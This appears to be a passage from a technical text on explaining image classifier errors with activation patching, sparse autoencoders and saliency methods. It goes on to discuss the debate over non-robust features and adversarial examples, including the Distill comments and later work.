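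Some classes overlap so much that the label is close to arbitrary. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) point out that ImageNet has one class for typewriter keyboards and another for space bars, and that the photographs in both are nearly identical. An interpreter who looks for the feature that favours "space bar" will find one, but it may respond to any keyboard. Hendrycks and colleagues left such classes out of ImageNet-A, their collection of unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Even so, they estimate that people classify only about 90% of these photographs correctly.

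Checking the labels can also remove too many pictures. An interpreter who discards every picture with a second object in it also loses the ones with hummingbird feeders and snow shovels, which are the most likely to reveal a spurious feature.

### Two class scores

Each class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the final layer, so the lead of the wrong class over the right one is also a sum, with one term per feature:

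z_wrong − z_right = Σᵢ (w_wrong,i − w_right,i) hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the activation of feature i, and the two w's are its weights for the two classes. Suppose the mailbox network has only three features in its final layer.

| Feature | Activation | Weight for "shovel" | Weight for "mailbox" | Contribution to the lead of "shovel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 4 | 1.0 | 0 | +4.0 |
| Upright pole | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
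| Box | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | −4.5 |

"Shovel" scores 7.0 and "mailbox" 5.5, so "shovel" leads by 1.5. The pole also supports "mailbox", and it contributes half as much to the lead as the snow does. Looking only at the score for "shovel" would make the pole seem almost as important as the snow, because the pole adds 3.0 to that score and the snow adds 4.0.

These contributions come from arithmetic on the final layer. For features in earlier layers, the interpreter has to intervene. Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, or to its average over many pictures, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. To ablate an SAE feature, the interpreter subtracts its share, aᵢvᵢ, from the layer's activations. Activation patching replaces a feature's activation with its activation on another picture. Suppose the network correctly classifies a summer photograph of the same mailbox, with activations of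 0.5 for snow, 1.5 for the pole and 3.5 for the box.

| Run | "Shovel" | "Mailbox" | Lead of "shovel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter picture | 7.00 | 5.50 | +1.50 |
| Winter picture, snow set to 0 | 3.00 | 5.50 | −2.50 |
| Winter picture, pole set to 0 | 4.00 | 4.50 | −0.50 |
| Winter picture, pole set to its average of 1 | 5.50 | 5.00 | +0.50 |
| Summer picture | 2.75 | 6.00 | −3.25 |
| Winter picture, snow patched from summer | 3.50 | 5.50 | −2.00 |
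| Winter picture, pole patched from summer | 6.25 | 5.25 | +1.00 |

Setting either the snow feature or the pole feature to zero corrects the answer, but setting the pole feature to its average does not. A pole activation of exactly zero may rarely occur in photographs of mailboxes, so the network's answer in that state is weak evidence of how it normally works. A patched activation at least comes from a real picture, and *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide for researchers, recommends patching over ablation in most situations.

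To compare patches, researchers calculate the fraction of the gap between the two pictures that each one closes. If d is the lead of the wrong class, then

R = (d_patched − d_error) / (d_correct − d_error)

For the snow, R = (−2.00 − 1.50) / (−3.25 − 1.50) = 0.74. The pole closes 11% of the gap and the box closes the rest. It is better to measure d with class scores than with probabilities, because a probability that is already near zero can't fall much further, so it hides the components that count against the right answer. Rathi and Yu give this reason in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, citing *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023).

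As with CLIP's finance unit, the feature that the patch identified fired as described. The error comes from the weight of 1.0 connecting snow to "shovel".

Patching a direction in a layer, rather than a single unit, carries another risk. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let c_A and c_B be how far the activations of pictures A and B extend along it. *An interpretability illusion for activation patching* shows that patching v from B into A turns A's activations h_A into

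h_A + (c_B − c_A)v

Patching can mislead when v lies halfway between a direction that the later layers ignore and one along which the pictures are alike. If the pictures differ along the first direction, the patch adds some of v, and with it some of the second direction. If the later layers respond to the second direction, the answer changes, even though that direction had nothing to do with the difference between the pictures. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, conclude that controlling the output through a direction does not establish that the feature is there. To check, the interpreter can remove from v whatever the later layers ignore and patch again. In the misleading case the answer stays the same, because the pictures are alike along what is left.

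Testing thousands of features one at a time is slow. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposes estimating each feature's effect by multiplying the gradient of d with respect to the feature's activation by the change in that activation. This avoids a separate run for every feature, but it assumes that the effect is proportional to the change. The interpreter should therefore use the estimates to choose a shortlist of features, then measure their effects by patching each one.

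### A photograph and its attacked copy

The winter and summer pictures differ in more than snow. The light is different and the trees may have leaves, so a patch could correct the answer because of any of these differences. An adversarial example and its original photograph make a much better pair, because they show the same scene and differ only by changes too small to notice, so any difference between the two runs must come from the attack.

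Pairs can also be made in other ways, for other purposes. *Where To Look?* (2026) adds random noise to a picture, runs it through CLIP's image encoder and restores one activation at a time from the clean run. Noise destroys evidence without pushing the network towards a particular class, so the method finds the activations that support the right answer rather than those that caused a wrong one. *Neural Networks Decoded* (2024) starts from a misclassified picture, searches for the smallest change that makes the network classify it correctly, and then compares the two runs one group of layers at a time.

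In a Stanford course project, Rathi and Yu made adversarial pairs from 256 ImageNet photographs, using projected gradient descent to make GoogLeNet give a randomly chosen wrong class for each. They then copied one channel at a time from the clean run into the attacked run. In every pair, one channel stood out, with an R about 0.2 above the average channel. This may not be enough to correct the answer. If the right class leads by 10 on the clean picture and the wrong class leads by 10 on the attacked one, closing 20% of the gap still leaves the wrong class 6 ahead. Patching small groups of connected channels, mostly two or three at a time, closed 26% of the gap on average. In one case, this changed the network's answer from "ox" back to "wooden spoon", with 99.8% confidence.

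The attacks did not generally exploit the same channel. Across the 256 pairs, 184 different channels had the largest effect in at least one pair. Attacking a single photograph with 256 different target classes gave 54 such channels, and attacking 256 photographs with a single target gave 87. The channel with the largest effect therefore seems to depend on both the photograph and the target.

Nearly all of these channels (254 of 256) were in layer 32 or later, and Rathi and Yu infer that GoogLeNet processes the two pictures similarly in its early layers. The experiment doesn't establish this, because an attack could make small differences in hundreds of early channels, and patching any one of them would close little of the gap. Patching a whole early layer would fully restore the clean answer if everything the later layers receive passes through it.

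Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, edit features directly instead of copying them from a clean run. They trained an SAE in which some entries have to match named concepts, such as "beard", while the rest can represent anything. When a network classified photographs of men as women, they raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1, rebuilt the layer's activations and ran the rest of the network. This corrected errors, and in a vision transformer it worked better in the deeper layers. But a clean-shaven man has no beard, so the low score may have been accurate. The edit shows that the network treats beards as evidence of a man, but not why it misclassified the original photograph.

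Ding and colleagues also report that concept scores are less decisive when a network is wrong. At one layer of the transformer, the scores' average entropy, which is higher when they are less decisive, was 0.222 for correct answers about faces and 0.246 for wrong ones. The pattern was reversed in the transformer's first layer on ImageNet, with 0.225 for correct answers and 0.217 for wrong ones, although they call it consistent.

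### Zeroing one feature or thirty filters

An ordinary ResNet-50 uses 2,048 features in its final layer for every class, too many to inspect for each error. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the trained network but replaced its last layer with one that uses only 20 to 30 features per class. To do this, they added a penalty on the weights β to the training objective:

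λ [ ½(1 − α)‖β‖² + α‖β‖₁ ]

The second term penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives most weights to exactly zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

Wong and colleagues could correct more than 30% of the sparse network's errors, each by setting a single feature to zero. That share may not hold for the original network. They needed to know the correct class to choose which feature to remove, and the feature differs from picture to picture, so the method can help diagnose errors but doesn't by itself repair the classifier.

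Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, looked for the faulty parts throughout an ordinary ResNet-50. Their method, parameter-space saliency, asks how strongly the loss on a misclassified picture depends on each weight θᵢ:

sᵢ = | ∂L / ∂θᵢ |

Levin and colleagues averaged these values over each convolutional filter (the set of weights that produces one channel). Filters in early layers score highly on almost every picture, so the researchers subtracted each filter's average score over the validation images and divided by its standard deviation. A high score then meant that a filter mattered unusually much for the picture in question.

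Switching off about 30 of the top-ranked filters corrected 12% of the network's errors. Switching off more corrected fewer errors, because the network also uses some of these filters to recognize the right class. Switching off the top 100 lowered confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. The random filters serve as a baseline because damaging any part of a network will correct some errors by chance.

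For each misclassified picture, Levin and colleagues also adjusted the top-ranked filters with one training step on that picture alone. Adjusting 150 filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many pictures as adjusting the whole network. The adjustment also helped on other pictures with similar rankings, which often involved the same two classes. One group consisted of beagles and basset hounds that the network had confused, photographed from above or with their legs out of view. Leg length is a major difference between the two breeds, so the ranking helped identify a plausible reason for the error.

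Both methods use the network's own units and filters, each of which may respond to several unrelated things. Later work has often used SAE features instead.

### From the feature back to the picture

After identifying the feature that caused an error, an interpreter still has to explain what in the image activated it. Wong and colleagues tested whether people could recognize that pattern. They showed annotators a misclassified image with two feature visualizations, one for the top feature of the class the network chose and one for the top feature of the correct class. The annotators did not know either class. They said the feature for the network's class matched the image in 70.7% of cases and matched it better than the other feature in 60.1%. When the researchers replaced that feature with a randomly chosen one, the figures fell to 16.6% and 10.6%.

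People can often see the pattern that misled the network, and the comparison with random features shows that they weren't agreeing to every pattern they were shown. But the test doesn't show that the pattern activated the feature, because a picture can contain red tips while the feature responds to something beside them. The visualizations that Wong and colleagues present also come from adversarially trained networks, because visualizations from standard networks are often hard to read.

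Shen and Huang found that people guessed a network's wrong answers less accurately when they saw saliency maps, which highlight the regions of a picture that most affected the network's answer. They showed 150 online workers misclassified pictures along with the correct labels and asked them to pick the network's wrong answer from five options. In the first experiment, workers were right 73% of the time with saliency maps and 81% without them. In a second experiment, which kept the two groups of workers separate and gave both the same pictures, the figures were 63% and 73%.

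The maps did the most harm when the wrong class looked similar to the right one or when the network seemed to have relied on the surroundings. Because the other four options were random ImageNet classes, workers could often guess the answer from the picture alone, and the maps may have distracted them. The study is a reason for caution about giving saliency maps to untrained users, but it doesn't test descriptions of internal features.

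The object that seems to have caused an error can also be only part of the cause. Levin and colleagues describe a photograph of a great white shark that a network classified as a killer whale. The photograph also contained a seal, which might look like a killer whale, but covering the seal did not change the classification. They then traced the ten top-ranked filters back to the pixels that affected them most, which included parts of a boat as well as the seal. Covering those pixels corrected the classification. They suggest that the network had learned to associate killer whales with sea creatures near man-made structures, and they note that ImageNet's killer whales often appear beside such structures.

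For SAE features in a vision transformer, CaFE, described earlier, can find the responsible patches. With any of these methods, covering part of a picture adds a new shape to it. To control for this, Levin and colleagues covered the same number of random pixels outside the object in a larger set of misclassified pictures and found no significant effect.

### New pictures for an old explanation

If snow made the network predict "shovel", snow should also raise the score for "shovel" in other pictures without shovels. The interpreter should record whether the feature fires and whether the prediction changes. If the feature fires on a snowy church but the network still predicts "church", the description of the feature has passed the test, and other evidence has outweighed the snow.

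Levin and colleagues pasted the suspect region from the shark picture into 40 other photographs of great white sharks. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. The region has a reliable but small effect, so something else in the original photograph must have brought the network close to the wrong answer. Wong and colleagues edited photographs by hand, adding a chain-link fence to get the answer "ballplayer" and water to get "snorkel". Such edits consistently changed the sparse network's answer and sometimes changed the original network's answer too.

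ImageNet-A is a good source of conditions to test. After viewing tens of thousands of candidate pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers associated wood with nails, leafy branches with capuchin monkeys and dumpsters with garbage trucks. Classifiers also applied some concepts too broadly, labeling thin radiating lines as a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders) and tricycles as bicycles. But we can't estimate from the dataset how common each error is, because the researchers shortlisted at most 15 pictures of any one confusion before making their final selection.

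Some failures are hard to describe this way. In a video of a swimming alligator, the network's answer changed from frame to frame and included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". An interpreter might trace each answer to a feature without finding any condition that the frames share.

### Finding and removing spurious features

A vision transformer has features in every layer, so an interpreter may want to know how earlier features combine into the one that misled it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains an SAE on each layer and traces the answer backwards. In the last layer, the method selects the few features that contribute most to the class score. In the layer before, it selects those that contribute most to the ones already selected, and so on down to the first layer. It estimates the importance of a connection from feature u to a later feature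 d as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) (∂d/∂u) (u − u′)

where m is the score of the class relative to the average class and u′ is the median activation of u. This is attribution patching applied to one connection at a time.

Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them. In one photograph, the method traced the "freight car" feature to three features in the previous layer, for graffiti, containers and wheels. Using a single photograph per class, the researchers found a spurious feature like graffiti in each of seven classes and ablated it. They compared pictures of the real object with pictures that had only the spurious feature. The real object got the higher class score in 85.4% of these pairs before the ablation and 90.4% after it. SpuFix, a method that analyses the whole training set for each class, reached 91.7%. The ablation reduced overall accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

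These results are good for an intervention that requires so little data. But earlier research had already found spurious features in the seven classes, so the experiment doesn't show how often an interpreter would find an unknown one. Accuracy fell only slightly across all of ImageNet, but it could have fallen more on freight cars that are hard to recognize without their graffiti.

Kang and colleagues look for spurious features from the other end, by removing parts of the picture. A vision transformer can run with one of the picture's 196 patches missing, so there is no need to paint over it. If p is the network's confidence in the correct class and p₋ₖ its confidence without patch k, the influence of the patch is Δₖ = p − p₋ₖ. They compare patches inside and outside the box that annotators drew around the object:

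M = (largest Δₖ outside the box) / (largest Δₖ inside the box)

If the most influential background patch lowers the confidence by 0.12 when removed, and the most influential object patch lowers it by 0.08, M is 1.5. For a standard vision transformer, M averaged 0.64 on photographs that all three tested models classified correctly and 0.94 on photographs that at least one misclassified. A second measure, which compares the average influence outside and inside the box, was slightly higher for the correctly classified photographs (0.54 against 0.51). The evidence therefore links errors to a few strong patches outside the box, such as watermarks, rather than to greater use of the surroundings in general.

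A high M can also result from how the annotators drew the box. Among the pictures that all three models classified correctly, the standard transformer's highest average M was 4.99, for "space bar", where the annotators boxed a small part of a keyboard. Because Δₖ measures support for the correct class, it doesn't directly show what supported a wrong one. To trace an error, the interpreter should measure how each patch changes the wrong class's lead, then look for features that fire on the most influential patches.

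Training can change how much weight a network gives to features it already has. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, first trained an SAE on CLIP's image encoder and then trained the encoder further on ImageNet, with two penalties:

λ₁ ‖Δr − DΔs‖² + λ₂ · (1/p) Σ |sₖ|, summed over features that were inactive before

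Δr is the change in a picture's vector, Δs is the change in its SAE features, D is the SAE's dictionary, and p is the number of features. The first term penalizes changes that the dictionary can't express. The second penalizes the use of features that the original model did not use for that picture.

The original model misclassified one photograph of a pirate ship as a schooner. Its schooner feature was the most active, followed by its pirate-ship feature. After the training, the two features swapped places and the model classified the photograph correctly. The swap could explain the correction, but this evidence comes from comparing two models without intervening in either. Restoring the old activations of these two features in the new model would show whether it misclassified the photograph as a schooner again.

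| CLIP encoder (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary training | 81.3% | 44.5% |
| Training with a simple penalty on ‖Δr‖² | 82.8% | 52.4% |
| Training with the SAE penalties | 82.9% | 52.6% |

Ordinary training raised accuracy on ImageNet and lowered it on ImageNet-A, which suggests that the network came to rely on patterns that hold only in ImageNet's photographs. The simple penalty produced almost all of the improvement that the SAE penalties did, and Morelli and colleagues call the difference marginal. The SAE also provides a record of which features changed.

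The table also shows how much accuracy on ImageNet-A has risen since 2019, when DenseNet-121 scored about 2%. The CLIP encoder used here is one of the smaller ones, so its scores aren't the best that current models can achieve. It already classifies half of the images correctly, so researchers should check that an old example still produces an error before explaining it.

### Errors that no single feature explains

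Wong and colleagues' comparison of the two final layers shows why many errors have no single cause. Removing the ten features with the largest weights for each class cut the sparse network's accuracy from 72.2% to 10.8%. The ordinary network still scored 55.2%, because hundreds of smaller contributions made up for the loss. An error in an ordinary network can also be the sum of many small contributions, none large enough to change the answer when removed.

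Features can also substitute for one another. Suppose a later unit supports "shovel" if the picture has snow or a pole. In a picture with both, ablating either feature alone changes nothing, because the other still activates the unit. An interpreter who tests one feature at a time will wrongly conclude that neither contributes to the error. If the unit instead requires both features, ablating either one corrects the error, but patching only one into a picture that has neither doesn't produce it. Patching in both directions, from the correct run into the wrong one and vice versa, helps because the two can give different results.

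Testing combinations soon requires many runs, since even 30 features form 435 pairs. Interpreters can instead add features to the patch in order of their estimated effect until the answer changes. This nearly always succeeds eventually, because patching everything in a layer restores the other picture's answer. The number of features needed is therefore informative only when compared with the number needed if they are chosen at random. If 12 chosen features correct the answer but it takes 200 random ones, the 12 probably matter.

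SAEs leave a further gap. The dictionary rebuilds a layer's activations h only approximately, as ĥ, and the remainder e = h − ĥ also reaches the later layers. In the final layer, the lead of the wrong class therefore has two parts:

z_wrong − z_right = (w_wrong − w_right) · ĥ + (w_wrong − w_right) · e

Suppose "shovel" leads "mailbox" by 1.5, with the SAE features together contributing −0.5 and the remainder contributing 2.0. The features then push the result toward "mailbox", so no list of them can explain why the network predicted "shovel".

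Morelli and colleagues' SAE left 22% of the variance in CLIP's activations unexplained. The unexplained share of any one answer may differ from 22%, because the remainder may lie along directions that the class scores ignore, or along the one direction that separates two similar classes. The residual replacement model includes each layer's remainder as a separate item, so an interpreter can at least see when it ranks among the main contributors.

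To find out whether the remainder matters for a particular error, the interpreter can replace h with ĥ and run the rest of the network. If the network gives the same wrong answer, the features in the dictionary are enough to produce it. If the answer becomes correct, the error depended on something the SAE failed to capture. The interpreter should also run this test on images the network classifies correctly, because a poor reconstruction can change answers for unrelated reasons.

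## Explaining adversarial examples by faint patterns in the training data

Activation patching can show which channels led to the wrong answer on an attacked photograph, but not why those channels respond to a change that nobody can see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that attacks alter patterns that people don't notice but that occur in ordinary photographs and help networks to classify them. Many researchers had previously assumed that networks had picked up chance patterns in their training images, in which case an interpreter could treat the response as a defect and leave it out of the explanation. That assumption doesn't easily explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different design and different training images, since the two are unlikely to have picked up the same chance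 patterns.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues start with two classes, numbered y = +1 and y = −1. They call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature, so "furriness" counts as one whether or not a network tracks it. They scale each function to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the class label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

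E stands for the average over all images. A useful feature is also robust if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

The minimum is over all permitted changes. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but the attacker can push the second average below zero, so the feature then points to the wrong class.

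An invented example shows how a pattern can be both informative and fragile. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 255. Suppose that in dog photographs half of these values are on average one step higher than usual and the other half one step lower, and that cat photographs have the reverse pattern. If each value also varies independently by about 50 steps, nobody could see the difference, but a program that combines the evidence from all 3,072 values could tell dogs from cats 87% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by two steps can turn the dog pattern into the cat pattern, or the reverse, which would reduce the program's accuracy to 13%. On the scale of the formulas, the usefulness is 0.74 and the attack lowers it by 1.49, to about −0.74.

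*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that for any pattern that is a weighted sum of colour values, usefulness under attack equals ordinary usefulness minus the largest shift the attacker can cause.

Ordinary training teaches a network to use any feature that lowers the loss, whether it is an animal's tail or a faint pattern in the pixels. Adversarial training minimizes the loss after the worst permitted change to each image, which discourages the network from relying on features that an attacker can reverse.

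### Training without the faint patterns

To test this account, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They couldn't edit the patterns directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image x, they took another image at random and changed its pixels until the network's final-layer activations were close to those for x. The result is the image x_r that minimizes

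‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

where g gives the final-layer activations. They gave x_r the class label of x. The patterns that the robust network uses therefore still go with the label, while anything left over from the random starting image should not. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they made a second set with an ordinary network as the filter.

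| Training images and method | Unaltered photographs | Small attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Filtered by the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Filtered by an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the changed images produced a network with some resistance to attack, so the training method alone can't explain the vulnerability. However, the filter was imperfect, and the new network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one.

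The control images, which were filtered by an ordinary network, tend to look like their random starting pictures, yet a network trained on them classified 87.7% of real photographs correctly. A picture that looks like a frog can therefore have nearly the same final-layer activations as a photograph of a dog. When two pictures activate the same features, an interpreter can't assume they have anything visible in common.

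### Training on labels that look wrong

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept the faint patterns and made the visible content misleading. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter every CIFAR-10 training image slightly, until an ordinary network assigned it to the next class on the list. They then relabeled the image as that class, so birds became "cat" and deer became "dog", although the pictures looked the same as before. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. In a second version, they chose each new class at random. They also ran both versions on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups of animals.

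| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who learned the categories from the set with shifted labels would call every deer a dog and get almost every test photograph wrong. The network trained on that set had never seen a picture whose label looked right, yet it classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It could do this because PGD had added to each deer a faint pattern that the original network treats as evidence of a dog. The new network learned to answer "dog" when it detected that pattern. This could help it recognize real dogs only if photographs of real dogs also contain the pattern.

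The new network's wrong answers support this explanation. The visible content of its training images would have taught it to answer with the next class on the list, but it did so on only 16.2% of ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the experiment with perturbations made against an adversarially trained network. Small changes rarely alter that network's answer, so the perturbations should add few useful faint patterns. This time the new network gave the correct class 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5%.

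On this account, attacks transfer from one network to another because both have learned the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on images that had been perturbed against a ResNet-50 and given the shifted labels. Adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this set.

### What a readable description leaves out

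If a network relies on patterns that people can't see, an interpretation that includes only visible properties leaves out part of the mechanism. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of such a network can be both meaningful to people and faithful to how it works. They also object to methods that make explanations look more natural, because such methods hide patterns that the network finds predictive. In feature visualization, for example, the penalty that removes fine-grained noise may also remove some of what the unit responds to.

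The experiments don't show how large the missing part is. Faint patterns were enough for 43.7% accuracy, but the original network may rely on them for much less of its 95.3%. Adversarial training gives a rough indication. A network trained this way can make little use of faint patterns, yet it still classified 90.8% of unaltered photographs correctly, so visible patterns can evidently support most correct answers. An ordinary network may still rely a good deal on the faint ones, because nothing in its training discourages this.

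On this account, when a dog unit fires on an attacked photograph of a church, it may be responding to a faint pattern that usually accompanies dogs, much as it might respond to a dog's lead. The response would still be an error, but training may have favoured it because it helped with real dogs. An interpreter can keep the description "dog", but an explanation of what makes the unit fire has to mention the faint pattern, even if it has not yet been identified.

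### Objections to the relabeling experiment

The journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies, in August 2019. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, and that each successfully repeated the relabeling experiment with new code.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured a weakness in the version with random labels. Suppose a robust pattern has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. Random labels are at first unrelated to the pattern, but the attack then moves every image's value 0.1 towards its new label. This makes the pattern agree slightly with the labels, so a network can learn from it. This can't happen with shifted labels, because a cat relabelled "dog" still has a value of 0.9,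 which indicates a cat. Goh trained a simple classifier on ten robust patterns alone. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.5% after training on the random labels but 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the shifted ones. The 43.7% obtained with shifted labels is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% obtained with random labels, even though it is lower.

Goh's other comment is that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature covers two kinds of feature. One, which Goh calls an ensemble, adds up many weak, fragile patterns, as in the invented example of 3,072 colour values. The other, which Goh calls a containment, mixes one robust, useful pattern with one fragile, useless pattern. If the robust pattern has a usefulness of 0.6 and the fragile one has none, an equal mixture has a usefulness of 0.42, and an attacker can reverse it by changing only the useless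 part. A containment is therefore no evidence that fragile patterns carry information. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that their definition includes containments but argue that their results rule them out as the explanation. An attack on a containment would change only the useless part, so the new network would connect the useful part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs.

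In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered pictures that were all mislabeled, using another model's mistakes as the labels. This network also classified ordinary photographs better than one would expect. Engstrom and colleagues suggest how this could work. If the first model calls green pictures "frog", the new network can learn from those mistakes that frogs go with green. A network can therefore learn from wrong labels without any invisible pattern. In the relabeling experiment, the evidence for faint patterns comes from the small size of the changes, together with the control that used a robust network.

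### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns. Nakkiran trained one network f to attack and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, on the same task. At each step, the attack moves the image towards a wrong class c according to f, and also towards the right class y according to the other ten:

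xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ − α( ∇L(f, xₜ, c) + average of ∇L(fᵢ, xₜ, y) ) ]

The ten other networks counteract any change that adds a pattern all the networks use, which leaves the changes that fool only f. The table compares these attacks with ordinary PGD when the overall size of the change is limited.

| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
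| Relabeling experiment: true class | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Relabeling experiment: next class on the list | 27.3% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned from the visible content, as a person would. Nakkiran concludes that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well." An interpreter therefore needs to know how an adversarial example was made before deciding what it reveals. An example that fools only one network may be a good clue to that network's peculiarities, but it gives no reason to look for a matching pattern in the photographs.

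Even with PGD, the result depends on how the attack limits changes to the image. When Nakkiran limited the largest change to any colour value instead, the new network predicted the true class 23.7% of the time and the next class 40.4%. The faint patterns still helped, but the visible ones now had more influence.

Adversarial examples can also arise when the training data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran generated pictures that were all black or all white with a little noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple rule could classify these pictures even if an attacker changed every pixel by 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the training set, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test picture. Wrong labels can therefore make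 a network fragile, which is another reason to consider them when interpreting its features.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns, so fixing the bugs won't make networks robust. They add that Nakkiran's examples didn't transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, which supports their explanation of transfer. This defence is fair, but the claim is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

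Nakkiran also points out that, by the logic of the relabeling experiment, an attacker could change the training images imperceptibly, leave every label correct, and still cause the network to learn the wrong class for many ordinary photographs. Someone who inspected the training set for the cause of these errors would see nothing unusual.

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks related the paper to distribution shift, in which networks often fail when conditions differ from those of their training. They see non-robust features as a special case of the superficial correlations that cause such failures. A network that answers "shovel" because of snow would then be making the same kind of error as one that answers "dog" because of a faint pattern. For someone interpreting the network, the main difference is practical, since anyone can recognize snow and paste it into another picture. Engstrom and colleagues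 agree that networks should withstand far more than tiny perturbations.

### Tests since 2019

Later researchers have asked where else non-robust features occur and whether they matter when there is no attacker. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the relabeling experiment to medical images, which would all look mislabeled to a specialist. The paper treats any accuracy above chance as proof that a network is using non-robust features alone. But the target classes are random, and Goh's result shows that visible patterns can leak into a training set built this way, so accuracy only slightly above chance would be weak evidence.

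*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on Nakkiran's distinction. It separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which do not add or remove any pattern in the data, and notes that the theory of Ilyas and colleagues does not address these bugs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to overlap between a network's own features.

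*Natural Jammers* (2026) asks whether non-robust features can mislead a network on unaltered photographs. If they can, an interpreter may need them to explain everyday errors as well as attacks. The paper also describes two earlier results that narrow the account. Work from 2021 found that only some non-robust features cause the wrong answers on adversarial examples. Work from 2023 argued that these features help only networks that learn from labelled examples. If that is right, the features may reflect the training method as much as the photographs.

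### Patterns that the process creates

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks some of the patterns may be artefacts, a third possibility besides real patterns and random noise. Buckner defines artefacts as systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. For example, a viewer can learn from a lens flare where the light source is and how bright it is, but the flare's shape and colour depend on the lens as well as on the light.

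Buckner gives a more personal example in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). On one cycling route in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. Buckner had these auras nowhere else in Germany, so an aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, even though it was not a property of the forest.

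The relabeling experiment can't distinguish an artefact from a real pattern, because both can predict the class. Whether to discard an artefact depends on what someone wants to know and whether they understand its origin. For example, engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves, and the sum overshoots wherever the signal jumps. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. In a heart recording, it could help someone timing the beats but seriously mislead someone measuring the voltage to set a pacemaker. Similarly, a listener who doesn't know about the Doppler effect may think that a passing train's horn changes its note, while weather forecasters use the effect to measure speed.

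People who use a network to learn about dogs or proteins have reason to be suspicious of an artefact they don't understand, but anyone explaining the network itself can't discard the artefact, because the network uses it to reach its answers. They can still make the mistake of describing it as a property of dogs.

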